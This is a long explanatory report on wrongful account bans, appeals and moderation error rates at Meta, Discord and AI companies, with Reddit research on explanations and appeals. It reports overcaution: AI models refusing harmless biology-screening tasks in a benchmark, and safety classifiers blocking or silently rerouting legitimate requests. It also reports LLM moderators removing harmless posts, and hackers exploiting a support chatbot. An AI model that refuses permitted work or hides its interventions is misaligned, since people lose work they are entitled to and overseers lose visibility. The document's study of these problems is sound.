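User Rights keeps better records. Eder and colleagues, who work for User Rights and the moderation software company Tremau, report that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. Users got the result they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta.

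The Act requires platforms to publish the share of these decisions that they implement, which would let outsiders check the bodies' figures. It also lists implementing the decisions as one way very large platforms can reduce the risks their services create. A regulator could therefore treat repeated refusals to implement them as evidence about a platform's wider compliance, even though no single decision is binding.

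## Wrongful account bans at Meta and Discord

Meta rarely shows Appeals Centre Europe the content behind a suspension, so most public evidence of mistaken bans comes from users who complained to journalists.

### Complaints about Meta

In early June 2025, Instagram users in many countries began complaining that Meta had banned them without warning, according to TechCentral.ie's *Instagram users complain of massive bans*. Meta often accused them of child sexual exploitation. David, from Aberdeen, lost his Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts on 4 June, and Meta rejected his appeal. Arise News reports that journalists raised his case with Meta on 3 July. Meta restored his account within hours and wrote, "We're sorry that we got this wrong."

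Another man appealed for a month. Slashdot quotes a BBC report that a human moderator apparently rechecked his case in June and decided he had broken a rule. Meta restored his account at the end of July and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about him, Meta banned him from Instagram again and from Facebook for the first time. He got Facebook back two days later, but not Instagram. Meta never told any of the banned users in the BBC's examples which post had broken the rules.

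Users in at least five countries reported a new wave of bans in March 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes one user who said they lost 13 years of memories and could find no appeal button, but these reports come from unverified social media posts.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several cases The New York Times investigated that July. Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. Meta banned them for fraud and deception, rejected their appeal a week later and told them, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Because they live in the EU, they could presumably still go to an outside dispute body, though Meta could ignore its decision.

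Athenia Rodney runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn. She recovered the accounts only after the newspaper intervened.

### What Meta admitted

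Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly removed some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem with bans, according to TechRound. It also reversed individual bans, usually without explaining what had gone wrong. The Announcer's *Instagram wrongly accuses some users of breaching child sex abuse rules* reports that three of the first users to contact the BBC got their accounts back shortly after reporters asked about them. If Meta could recognise a mistake within hours of a journalist's call, it could probably have recognised it during the appeal, although reporters tend to choose persuasive cases and Meta has an interest in avoiding bad publicity.

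Users mostly blamed artificial intelligence, with some reason. Meta had written in May 2025 that language models were "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", as quoted by WYSU (2025). But Meta had not said that these models were banning people, and in the case that the BBC followed for months, a person had apparently confirmed the ban. Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts told The New York Times that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, Meta's older classifiers may have been responsible for those bans, rather than its new language models.

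The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans. Like appeals, these complaints cannot be used to calculate an error rate. The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans* reports that in July 2025 Meta removed 635,000 accounts for sexualised content involving children. Even a 1% error rate would mean that 6,350 people wrongly lost their accounts.

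### How a ban differs from a removed post

A user who appeals a removed post knows which post to defend, but an account ban may rest on much more than one post. According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), when someone reports an account, Meta examines its name, profile picture, record of violations and a few recent posts. It may also disable other accounts that belong to the same person. *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (Schneider, 2025) notes that since July 2025, Meta's rules have allowed it to disable accounts for liking or saving child abuse content. A user banned for this may have posted nothing wrong, and a notice that names only the broken rule gives them little to answer.

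Meta issues strikes for most violations and bans accounts that collect too many. Strikes expire after a year. For the most serious violations, such as child sexual exploitation, Meta bans an account after a single offense, which the Oversight Board calls "one and done".

When a single flag is enough for a ban, a very small error rate per picture can become a much larger one per person. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless picture in a million, and nobody checks its flags. A user with 5,000 pictures then has about a 1 in 200 chance of a wrongful ban. If Meta required two flags and the errors were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 80,000. Errors are not fully independent in practice, because a parent who posts one family photograph that confuses the classifier may post many similar ones. But the calculation still shows why a person should check a single flag before the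 user is banned.

A ban can also prevent the user from contesting it. Members of the public told the Board that they could not appeal, read the reasons or download their own photographs. Reaching a human at Meta often requires Meta Verified, a paid service that is only available to people with an account. Some banned users opened new accounts just to subscribe and still got no useful help. Others had their new accounts banned too, because Meta's rules forbid people to return after a ban.

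Meta can restore a removed post months later if it keeps a copy, but it told the Hansons that it would delete all their information, so the loss may become permanent.

### The Oversight Board upholds a ban

On 4 June 2026, the Board issued its first decision on a permanent ban, in a case Meta had referred. Users still cannot appeal bans to the Board, although it has received a great many complaints about bans since 2020.

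In 2025, Meta disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third insulted her sexually. She complained to people she knew at Meta, and reviewers removed the insult but took no action on the threats. They found the threats and banned the account only after a second complaint. The Board agreed with the ban. Three of the posts Meta had referred to it contained no threat, and the Board agreed with their removal too. It found that the threats were not figurative and that no public interest excused them.

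It nevertheless criticised how Meta handles bans. The journalist was in danger for a long time because Meta did not review the threats promptly, and someone without her contacts would have had no recourse. The delay was also unfair to the account's owner, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had penalised him sooner.

The Board found Meta's published rules hard to follow and in places contradictory. According to one page, a user might lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes; according to another, after ten. Neither page made clear that Meta never temporarily suspends Instagram accounts for breaking its content rules. It only stops them from streaming live, which has little effect on people who don't stream, and users with 1,000 or fewer followers can't stream anyway. Meta had imposed this restriction on the account ten times before banning it. The Board wanted intermediate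 penalties, such as making an account read-only for a fixed period.

The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its conditions for submission, many from people who said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material or had rejected their appeals within moments. An almost instant rejection is good evidence that no person read the appeal, but not that software made the original decision. The Board treated these reports as anecdotal. It could not test them in this case, because the threats were plain and Meta's internal experts had reviewed the account before banning it.

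### Principles for notice and appeals

Since the case was a pilot, the Board issued general principles for social media companies and made no formal recommendations to Meta. Several concern notice and appeals:

- A company should tell users which rule they broke, and what part automation played in reviewing their behaviour and imposing the penalty.
- Banned users should still be able to see the reasons and appeal, for example through a page showing the account's status.
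- Users should be able to explain themselves in writing, perhaps with labels such as "it's satire" that correspond to exceptions in the rules.
- Companies should give priority to human review in "edge cases", especially for one-and-done bans.

The Board added that an appeal is ineffective if the same automated process considers it again, "expecting different results with the same inputs".

It did not define "edge case". If software selects edge cases by their closeness to the threshold score, it will miss mistakes made with high confidence, which may include flagging a picture that closely resembles abuse. Sending every appeal against a one-and-done ban to a person would avoid this. If half of the 635,000 account holders mentioned above had appealed and each review took ten minutes, about 30 full-time reviewers could have handled them all in a year.

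The Board also wants companies to publish how many accounts they disable under each one-and-done rule, broken down by region and language. Its list does not include how many users appeal or how many get their accounts back, so a company could publish everything on it without revealing its overturn rate or reversal share.

Meta does not appear to have published a formal response to the Oversight Board's decision. The Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) still listed Meta's implementation as "upcoming" after the decision. Because the Board upheld the ban and made no formal recommendations, Meta had nothing to reverse, accept or refuse. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later cases about accounts.

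### Language models replace reviewers

By the time of the decision, Meta was already shifting reviewers' work to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. On 19 March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside moderation companies. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people would still make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement". In a second announcement, Meta (2026) promised only that people would "play a key role" in such decisions, which could mean much less. If Constantin is right that the rejection of Hanson's appeal was automated, Meta either did not keep the stronger promise or had not yet made it.

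In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta. heise online's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), adds that Meta planned to have them handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. Neither this summary nor The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* specifies whether the "requests" include appeals. Meta promises a human decision on appeals against bans but not on appeals against removed posts, so models may already be deciding some appeals over posts.

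Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past appeal decisions, according to heise online. If reviewers wrongly upheld David's ban and others like it, a model could learn to make the same mistake. As people decide fewer appeals, Meta will also have fewer new human judgements for correcting the models.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta claims that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations, based on tests since March. It compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only after it has consistently done better than the existing system. This procedure is sensible, but it would count a mistake as a correct decision if the model and the experienced reviewers both made it. Meta has not published the number of posts it tested, the reviewers' error rate or separate results for each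 rule.

It also has not said how many of the mistakes were harmless posts removed and how many were violations missed. In this invented example, reviewers and a model each judge the same 1,000 posts, 200 of which break a rule.

| | Human reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 150 | 165 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 35 |
| Harmless posts removed | 50 | 52 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 87 |

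The model makes 13% fewer mistakes and catches 10% more violations, but it removes slightly more harmless posts. Meta's real results may be better. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, Meta reported that its models caught twice as many violations as its reviewers and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. The much smaller average improvement suggests that the models perform worse on other rules, and they could be worse than people on some.

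The total number of mistakes also depends on the number of decisions. If the models make 15% more decisions than the reviewers did, they will make about as many mistakes as the reviewers. The 13% figure describes enforcement of content rules, so it is not evidence about bans based on account data or on who controlled the account.

Meta employees told the Financial Times that the company was moving too fast, that the models still removed or hid harmless content, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of how well they performed. Meta rejects this criticism. It has told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Neither summary identifies which model achieved the 13% improvement, and a result for one might not hold for the other.

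Meta has introduced an AI assistant that can explain why it removed a post and help people appeal. It has also begun letting some locked-out users in the United States and Canada use the assistant, which would help people who have no account from which to complain. But Constantin reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. As Rodney's case shows, a hijacker's behaviour can count against the account's owner.

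### Discord's bug

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, has explained one set of wrongful bans in much more detail. In early July 2026 it announced that it had mistakenly banned about 8,200 accounts since May and another 200 over the previous weekend. Its cofounder Stanislav Vishnevskiy said that the 200 had posted "grid-like" pictures and the other 8,200 or so had posted "other benign images", according to The Verge's *Discord accidentally banned over 8,000 people for posting grids* (2026). The grids included chessboards and the inventory screen from Minecraft. Dellinger's *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (2026) reports that one user said Discord had accused them of posting child abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot.

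*Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts* (donn, 2026) reproduces Discord's statement describing how the process should work. When an upload resembles known harmful material, the software should pause the user's uploads until a staff member has looked at the flagged item.

A bug made Discord's software ban the accounts when it should only have paused their uploads. Staff then reviewed the pictures and correctly cleared the users, but the same bug kept the bans in place. Many users blamed AI, and Discord does use machine learning elsewhere to look for child abuse material. PhotographyTalk's *Discord Wrongly Banned 8,200 Users Over Grid Images* (2026) identifies the tool as perceptual hashing. That would fit the pictures, since a chessboard and an inventory screen have a similar coarse layout. Discord has not published the algorithm or said whether the grids all matched a single bad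 entry in its matching bank.

Better matching would have reduced the bans, but the more serious failure was that the reviewers' decisions had no effect. Discord could have discovered this in May by listing accounts that were still banned after staff had cleared them, a list that should always be empty. Instead, the company acted after users compared their experiences in public. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) traces the controversy to one user's post on X about the grids. Discord did not say in its statement how many of the 8,400 had already appealed, or what became of their appeals.

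One bug had caused all the bans, so Discord could restore the accounts together, as a service can after finding a wrong entry in a matching bank. Discord announced the restoration in a thread on X and asked anyone who still had a problem to reply there. The announcement did not mention individual explanations. In a note attached to it, X users disputed that everyone had got their account back.

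## Account bans and blocked requests at AI companies

Social media companies mostly judge what people publish, while AI companies also judge what people type or upload in private and what the model writes in reply. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ban users who break their rules. Anthropic also blocks single requests, or has a weaker model answer them, without banning the user.

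### From a flag to a report

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as versions of Claude that have been instructed or further trained to detect particular violations. Several can monitor a conversation at once. The company also compares hashes of uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists, and adds that staff "may review" flagged content.

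In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI said it checks all images and videos uploaded to its consumer services against known abuse material and runs classifiers from Thorn, a child-protection charity. When a classifier flags a file, OpenAI temporarily removes it and a moderator looks at it. If the moderator finds it illegal, OpenAI removes it permanently and reports it to NCMEC.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) breaks down the company's 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026 by detection method. Hash matches led to 12,614 reports, and a classifier for new images led to 2,018, or about one in seven of the total. Another 193 concerned offences such as grooming, and the published categories do not account for the remaining 254. Anthropic does not say on that page whether a person confirms an image before it is reported, or how many flags its staff reject.

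OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the same six months, according to its *Trust & transparency*, compared with 75,027 in the first half of 2025. OpenAI can report the same user or picture more than once, so these figures are not counts of offenders.

### What banned users can do

Anthropic's help page on appeals lists three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking its terms of service. In their current policies, the two companies promise users less than EU rules on notice and complaints would require of a social media platform.

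| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a ban | Lists general reasons on a help page | "May notify" the user with details and reasons |
| Promise to disclose automation | None in the policy | None in the policy |
| Appeal against a ban | Form, after logging in | Email or support request |
| Appeal against a warning | Email | Email or support request |
| Who decides an appeal against a ban | The safeguards team "can further investigate" | A human agent, according to the report for 2024; the current policy does not specify |

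Users Anthropic has banned can still log in to delete their account or download their data, although some violations limit what they can download. This is better than Google's treatment of Mark, who lost his photographs.

OpenAI's 2024 report also stated that the violations behind account closures were typically found by manual review. However, in *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a reply to rvarella acknowledged a "known issue" that had wrongly deactivated some accounts. In *Account Deactivated by Glitched Fraud System Post-Incident*, another user complained that an "AI-assisted support" message had rejected their appeal without explanation. The complaint is unverified, and software may only have delivered a decision that a person made. If software made the decision, OpenAI did not handle that appeal as it described in 2024.

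EU law gives some of these users stronger rights, but it is hard to tell which users. Anthropic considers only some features of Claude.ai to be covered by the Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, which forbids leaving complaints to software alone. *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's designation in August 2026 made it the first standalone AI service under the European Commission's direct supervision. But ChatGPT was designated as a search engine, and Article 20 covers only platforms. In the six months to October 2025, Claude had far fewer than the 45 million monthly EU users needed for designation, according to Anthropic's *Designated point of contact for users in the EU*.

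### Reversals among 11.4 million bans

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals of bans, appeals and reversals. This table compares those totals across three half-years, starting with figures from Anthropic (2025). The percentages are calculated from the company's rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share appealed | Overturn rate | Reversal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
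| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. If wrongly banned users were more likely to appeal than other banned users by the same factor in both periods, and reviewers were equally accurate, the odds that a given ban was wrong rose about 3.5 times. But Anthropic may also have become more lenient on appeal, or reversed one large batch of mistaken bans.

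The reversal share of 0.37% could understate how often ordinary users are wrongly banned, either because few wronged users appeal or because most bans hit fraudulent accounts. If 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were fakes created in bulk, and nobody appealed those bans, the 42,000 reversals would be 3% of the 1.4 million bans on ordinary users. If only one wronged user in five appealed successfully, 210,000 of those bans, or 15%, would be wrong. Anthropic does not break down its bans by reason, so outsiders cannot check either assumption.

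OpenAI's main transparency page had no totals for bans or appeals on 17 November 2026. The company publishes EU data on complaints in separate spreadsheets, but its counting rules would complicate a comparison with Anthropic. It records warnings as suspensions, so a reversal rate based on suspensions would include people who never lost access. If one item leads to several actions, it counts each action separately. Google's EU report covers services such as Maps and Shopping, which are too different from a chatbot for a useful comparison.

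Anthropic's transparency page gave no accuracy figures for text, images, audio or video when checked on 26 November 2026, and neither did OpenAI's on 17 November. Both companies also fill in the EU's reporting template, where a breakdown by content type is optional.

The accuracy figure in OpenAI's 2024 report covers text and images together. A new moderation model improved by 42% on an internal test, using a score that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. If the gain is relative, the score might have risen from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.60 to 0.85. OpenAI did not give the starting score in the report or say whether the model judges images as accurately as text.

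### Requests that go to a weaker model

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The classifiers also screen for distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. When a classifier flags a request, an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it.

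The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* acknowledges that a user can therefore trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic gives more detail to developers who use its API, its interface for other programs. It tells them which classifier blocked the request, but this does not identify the file or passage responsible.

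When Anthropic blocks a request, the user can edit the message and retry, choose a weaker model or send feedback, but cannot appeal. OpenAI's policy describes appeals against enforcement actions, such as bans and warnings, without mentioning refused prompts.

Some users also have to pay for blocked requests, including harmless ones blocked by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers stop before the model has written anything. Anthropic says that charging discourages coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that false-positive rates are lowest in these three categories. It must therefore have compared the rates, but the help page does not give them.

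Researchers who expect repeated blocks can apply for wider access through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Verification helps where a better classifier alone could not, because a request to test a network for weaknesses may look the same whether it comes from the network's owner or an attacker. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the programmes as recently expanded and open to organisations, so a student working alone may find it harder to qualify.

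### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 originally switched models without notice when a request concerned the development of advanced AI. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that users learned of this from a 319-page safety document. Researchers objected, and the day after the release Anthropic promised to make every such switch visible and to give API users a reason. Anthropic estimated that the hidden restrictions would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

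Anthropic defended its choice in a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison. It said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it to find its limits. It also said that a hidden safeguard can cover fewer requests and produce "very few false positives". The company nevertheless called the choice "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

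Telling users about a block may therefore mean the classifier blocks more harmless requests. But a hidden mistake is harder to correct. A researcher whose harmless request went to the weaker model without notice would have had no reason to complain, and might have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at the task.

### False positives in ordinary use

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure covers ordinary traffic and includes requests that the classifiers were right to stop. To find the false-positive rate, someone would have to judge whether each request in a sample should have been stopped.

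The flag rate also depends on whether it is measured per session or per request. If each session contains 50 requests and each request has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, about 4.9% of sessions will include at least one flag.

The June figure is now out of date. In late June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new cybersecurity classifier and warned that it would flag more harmless coding requests. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. A cut of that size could be a drop from 2% of sessions to 0.3%, or from 0.2% to 0.03%. In September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5. None of these comparisons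 gives the current false-positive rate.

Even a published error rate would depend on what Anthropic counts as a mistake. Anthropic blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. In the September document, it defined false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, blocking a virologist's legitimate work is not a false positive if Anthropic intended to block virology. The false-positive rate could therefore be low even if many people who meant no harm had their requests blocked.

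### False positives in tests

Outside researchers can start with requests they know to be harmless. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening for dangerous genetic designs, tested several models on 100 sequences standing in for toxins and 100 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the harmless sequences, Opus 4.8 refused 18 and Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet 5 also refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins and Opus 4.8 refused 71. The task was to find dangerous sequences, so refusing to assess the stand-ins also prevented useful safety work.

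These rates have a clear denominator, but they don't show whether a classifier or the model itself refused, which can matter a lot. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on biology prompts and found that every refusal from an Anthropic model came from a content filter outside the model. The paper also reports results for 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse, but these measure how often models stop harmful requests, so they are not false-positive rates either.

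*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* measures the share of harmless multiple-choice exam questions that the classifier blocks, with Opus 4.8 as a control. This design helps isolate the classifier's effect, but exam questions are not typical of what people ask a chatbot. Anthropic can also adjust the classifier on its servers without changing the model, so a rate measured one week may be wrong the next.

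### Why blocked requests leave poor evidence

A person whose post is removed can ask for it back, but someone whose request is blocked usually wants an answer, and can often get one faster by rephrasing than by complaining. If a classifier blocked 1,000 harmless requests, and 600 users rephrased, 300 accepted an answer from a weaker model, 90 gave up and 10 sent feedback, the company would find only 1% of the mistakes by counting complaints.

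Counting blocks could overstate the number of blocked tasks. If 1,000 tasks are blocked, and 600 users rephrase and are each blocked twice more before succeeding, the company will record 2,200 blocks. Anthropic warns that users who return to the stronger model can be switched away from it again while the original request remains in the conversation. A successful retry also doesn't show whether the first block was a mistake, because the user may have clarified a harmless request or disguised a dangerous one.

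Auditing a random sample of blocked requests would avoid relying on complaints. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. Its staff could judge a sample of blocked requests before deleting them. This storage reduces privacy, since business customers can't opt out. Anthropic says it logs every time a person accesses the data.

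Auditors would still struggle to tell a security researcher from an attacker by reading one request. Anthropic could reduce this problem by running its ordinary classifiers on requests from organisations it has verified, without blocking anything, and counting the flags. Most of those flags would concern legitimate work, so the count would show how much legitimate research the ordinary safeguards prevent. It would not apply directly to other users, who ask fewer specialised questions.

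## Experiments on explanations, appeals and human reviewers

Rules on notice and appeals are based on the assumptions that explanations help users, that a chance to appeal makes a decision seem fairer, and that human reviewers catch the software's mistakes. Researchers have tested all three, often on Reddit, where volunteer moderators run separate communities called subreddits and much of their work is public.

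### Explanations and later violations

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to compare what users did after a post was removed with an explanation and without one. Users who received an explanation had lower odds of having another post removed, and explanations from human moderators worked no better than those from bots. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a forum discussion of the paper, one participant concluded that every removal should come with a reason the user can act on, even a canned one from a drop-down list.

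The study cannot establish that the explanations caused the improvement, because moderators chose who got one. They may have written to people who seemed to have made an honest mistake and silently removed posts by spammers. Suppose 20% of newcomers and 80% of spammers will have another post removed, whether or not they get an explanation. If moderators send explanations to 900 newcomers and 100 spammers, 26% of that group will have another post removed. If they send none to another 300 newcomers and 700 spammers, 62% will. Explanations would seem to cut later removals by more than half even though they had no effect. Regression can adjust for differences that researchers have measured, such as past posts, but not for a moderator's impression of someone's sincerity.

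Other observational studies have the same weakness. The Warrington College of Business describes research on about 10,000 Reddit users in which people broke fewer rules after a removal, especially if they had received an explanation or guidelines. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) matched users who had seen someone else's removal explanation with similar users who had not, and found that the bystanders later posted more. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) tried to separate cause from correlation in a debating community. It concluded that deleting a comment made its author less likely to break a rule immediately afterwards, but found no evidence that deletion caused other improvements.

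*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Longer explanations were associated with less resistance after routine removals but could backfire after serious violations, which complicates the advice to explain more. Users were most likely to comply, meaning that they neither posted much less nor kept breaking rules, after messages from bots. They were most likely to cut back their posting after messages from a shared moderators' account. The typical user in every group had no further removals, so the difference in compliance probably reflects mainly how much people kept posting. Bots may also deal with less serious mistakes, and messages about those would be less discouraging whoever sent them.

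Randomised trials avoid selection bias by choosing at random who sees a message. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) summarises two earlier trials. On Twitter, asking people to reconsider an offensive reply made them less likely to send it and led them to post fewer offensive tweets later. On the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, showing people a single screen of guidelines reduced the number of comments reported for review. In the paper's own trials, with 200,000 Nextdoor users, filtering offensive content changed what people saw but not how they behaved.

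These trials support explaining the rules before people post. They measure whether people behave better, and don't test notices sent after a classifier has removed something. A user who broke no rule has no behaviour to improve, but needs an explanation to contest the mistake. A platform could test whether specific explanations help by giving a random half of affected users the specific reason for the removal and the other half only the name of the rule, then comparing how many wrongful removals are reversed in each group. Reddit has run a large enough randomised experiment before, reported in *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), which enrolled 97,616 users in 63 days to test guidance for people drafting a post.

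### Appeals and perceived fairness

Research on procedural justice, the study of how people judge the way a decision was made, suggests that appeals help. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) summarises evidence that people see a process as fairer if they have a legitimate way to contest the result. They also see it as fairer when someone new hears the appeal instead of the original decision-maker.

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment on content moderation that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. Participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the automated decision was and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved any of these ratings. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision itself, but many also objected to automation, inconsistent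 enforcement or the purpose of moderation, and a better appeal form would not answer those objections.

The participants responded to hypothetical cases and always lost their appeals, whatever they wrote. The experiment therefore shows that an appeal people lose may not improve a platform's reputation. It can't show how people feel after an appeal that restores their account, and outcomes do affect satisfaction with moderation. It also doesn't justify dropping appeals, since an appeal can correct a mistake even if it leaves the user just as angry.

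Participants often asked for a human to review their case. In a follow-up study, *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues worked with users to design better ways of contesting decisions. Direct communication with moderators was among the users' main proposals. Providing it is expensive, and many appeals come from people who only want to insult the moderators.

### AppealMod

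Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023), in *AppealMod*, tested a way to save moderators' time in an experiment where users' appeals could succeed. They worked with the moderators of r/pics, a photo-sharing subreddit with more than 29 million members. Over four months in 2022, 880 users appealed against permanent bans. Software randomly selected 438 of the appeals to go straight to the moderators, as usual. A bot sent the other 442 users a form and hid their messages from the moderators until they had completed it.

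The form asked users to describe what they had done, which rule had led to the ban and how they might behave differently. It also asked which of five sample comments the community should allow. Users who finished the form took a median of just under five minutes. Moderators then saw the answers and could talk to the user before making the final decision.

| | Usual process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
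| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Toxic appeals moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Bans lifted | 48 | 42 |
| Bans lifted, as a share of appeals seen | 11% | 32% |

The form cut the number of appeals that moderators had to read by 70%. Users completed it in 32.7% of the appeals that rudeness-scoring software classed as non-toxic and 8.7% of those it classed as toxic. Users who completed the form were also more likely to hear from a person, because moderators answered 80% of the appeals they saw, compared with 60% under the usual process.

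The last row of the table shows how much an overturn rate depends on the appeal process. The rate nearly tripled, although the form did not affect the accuracy of the original bans.

The number of lifted bans does not show how many bans were mistaken either, because some of the 90 successful appellants had presumably broken the rules and been forgiven. Moderators told the researchers that they were more likely to lift a ban if the user apologised, and *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) found the same pattern among blocked Wikipedia users. Favouring apologies could disadvantage wrongly banned users, who cannot honestly say which rule they broke or promise to do better, and who may look unrepentant if they insist on their innocence.

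### Whether deserving users gave up

Moderators lifted six fewer bans among users who got the form, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to show that the form did no harm, since the counts are compatible with anything from about 40% fewer successful appeals to nearly 30% more. The form could also have changed who succeeded without much changing the total, if it helped some users make a better case but led others who would have won to give up.

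The researchers trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from a user's first message whether moderators would lift the ban. Users with better predicted chances were more likely to finish the form, so the form discouraged weak appeals more than strong ones. But according to the published regression, a user with a 50% predicted chance of success would finish it only about two times in three, so some people with good cases probably gave up.

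Atreja and colleagues' counts don't establish their claim that users who abandoned their appeals were either insincere or toxic. Of the 311 abandoned appeals, 259 were not toxic, and nobody checked whether the people who wrote those were sincere. The researchers acknowledge that the English-language form may have deterred people whose first language is not English. Moderators could have found out more by judging a random sample of the abandoned appeals.

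A bad notice can also cause an appeal to fail. In a three-week pilot, 11 of the 34 users who completed the form said they did not know why they had been banned, even though the ban message gave a reason. The researchers then added a question that made users copy the reason from the message. They exempted users whose message gave no reason, since those users could not have answered the questions.

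Extra steps may burden some groups more than others. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, based on interviews with people who had lost their accounts, describes significant barriers for transgender users and sex workers in particular. A platform that adds a form should therefore check which users abandon it, as well as how much time it saves.

### Reviewers who defer to the software

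The user who finishes the form still needs a reviewer who is willing to disagree with the original decision. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people are generally bad at disagreeing with automated decisions. Green compared the assumptions behind 41 laws, guidelines and other policies that call for human oversight of algorithms with research on how people use automated advice.

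Much of that research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also reject good advice. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and some did so more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

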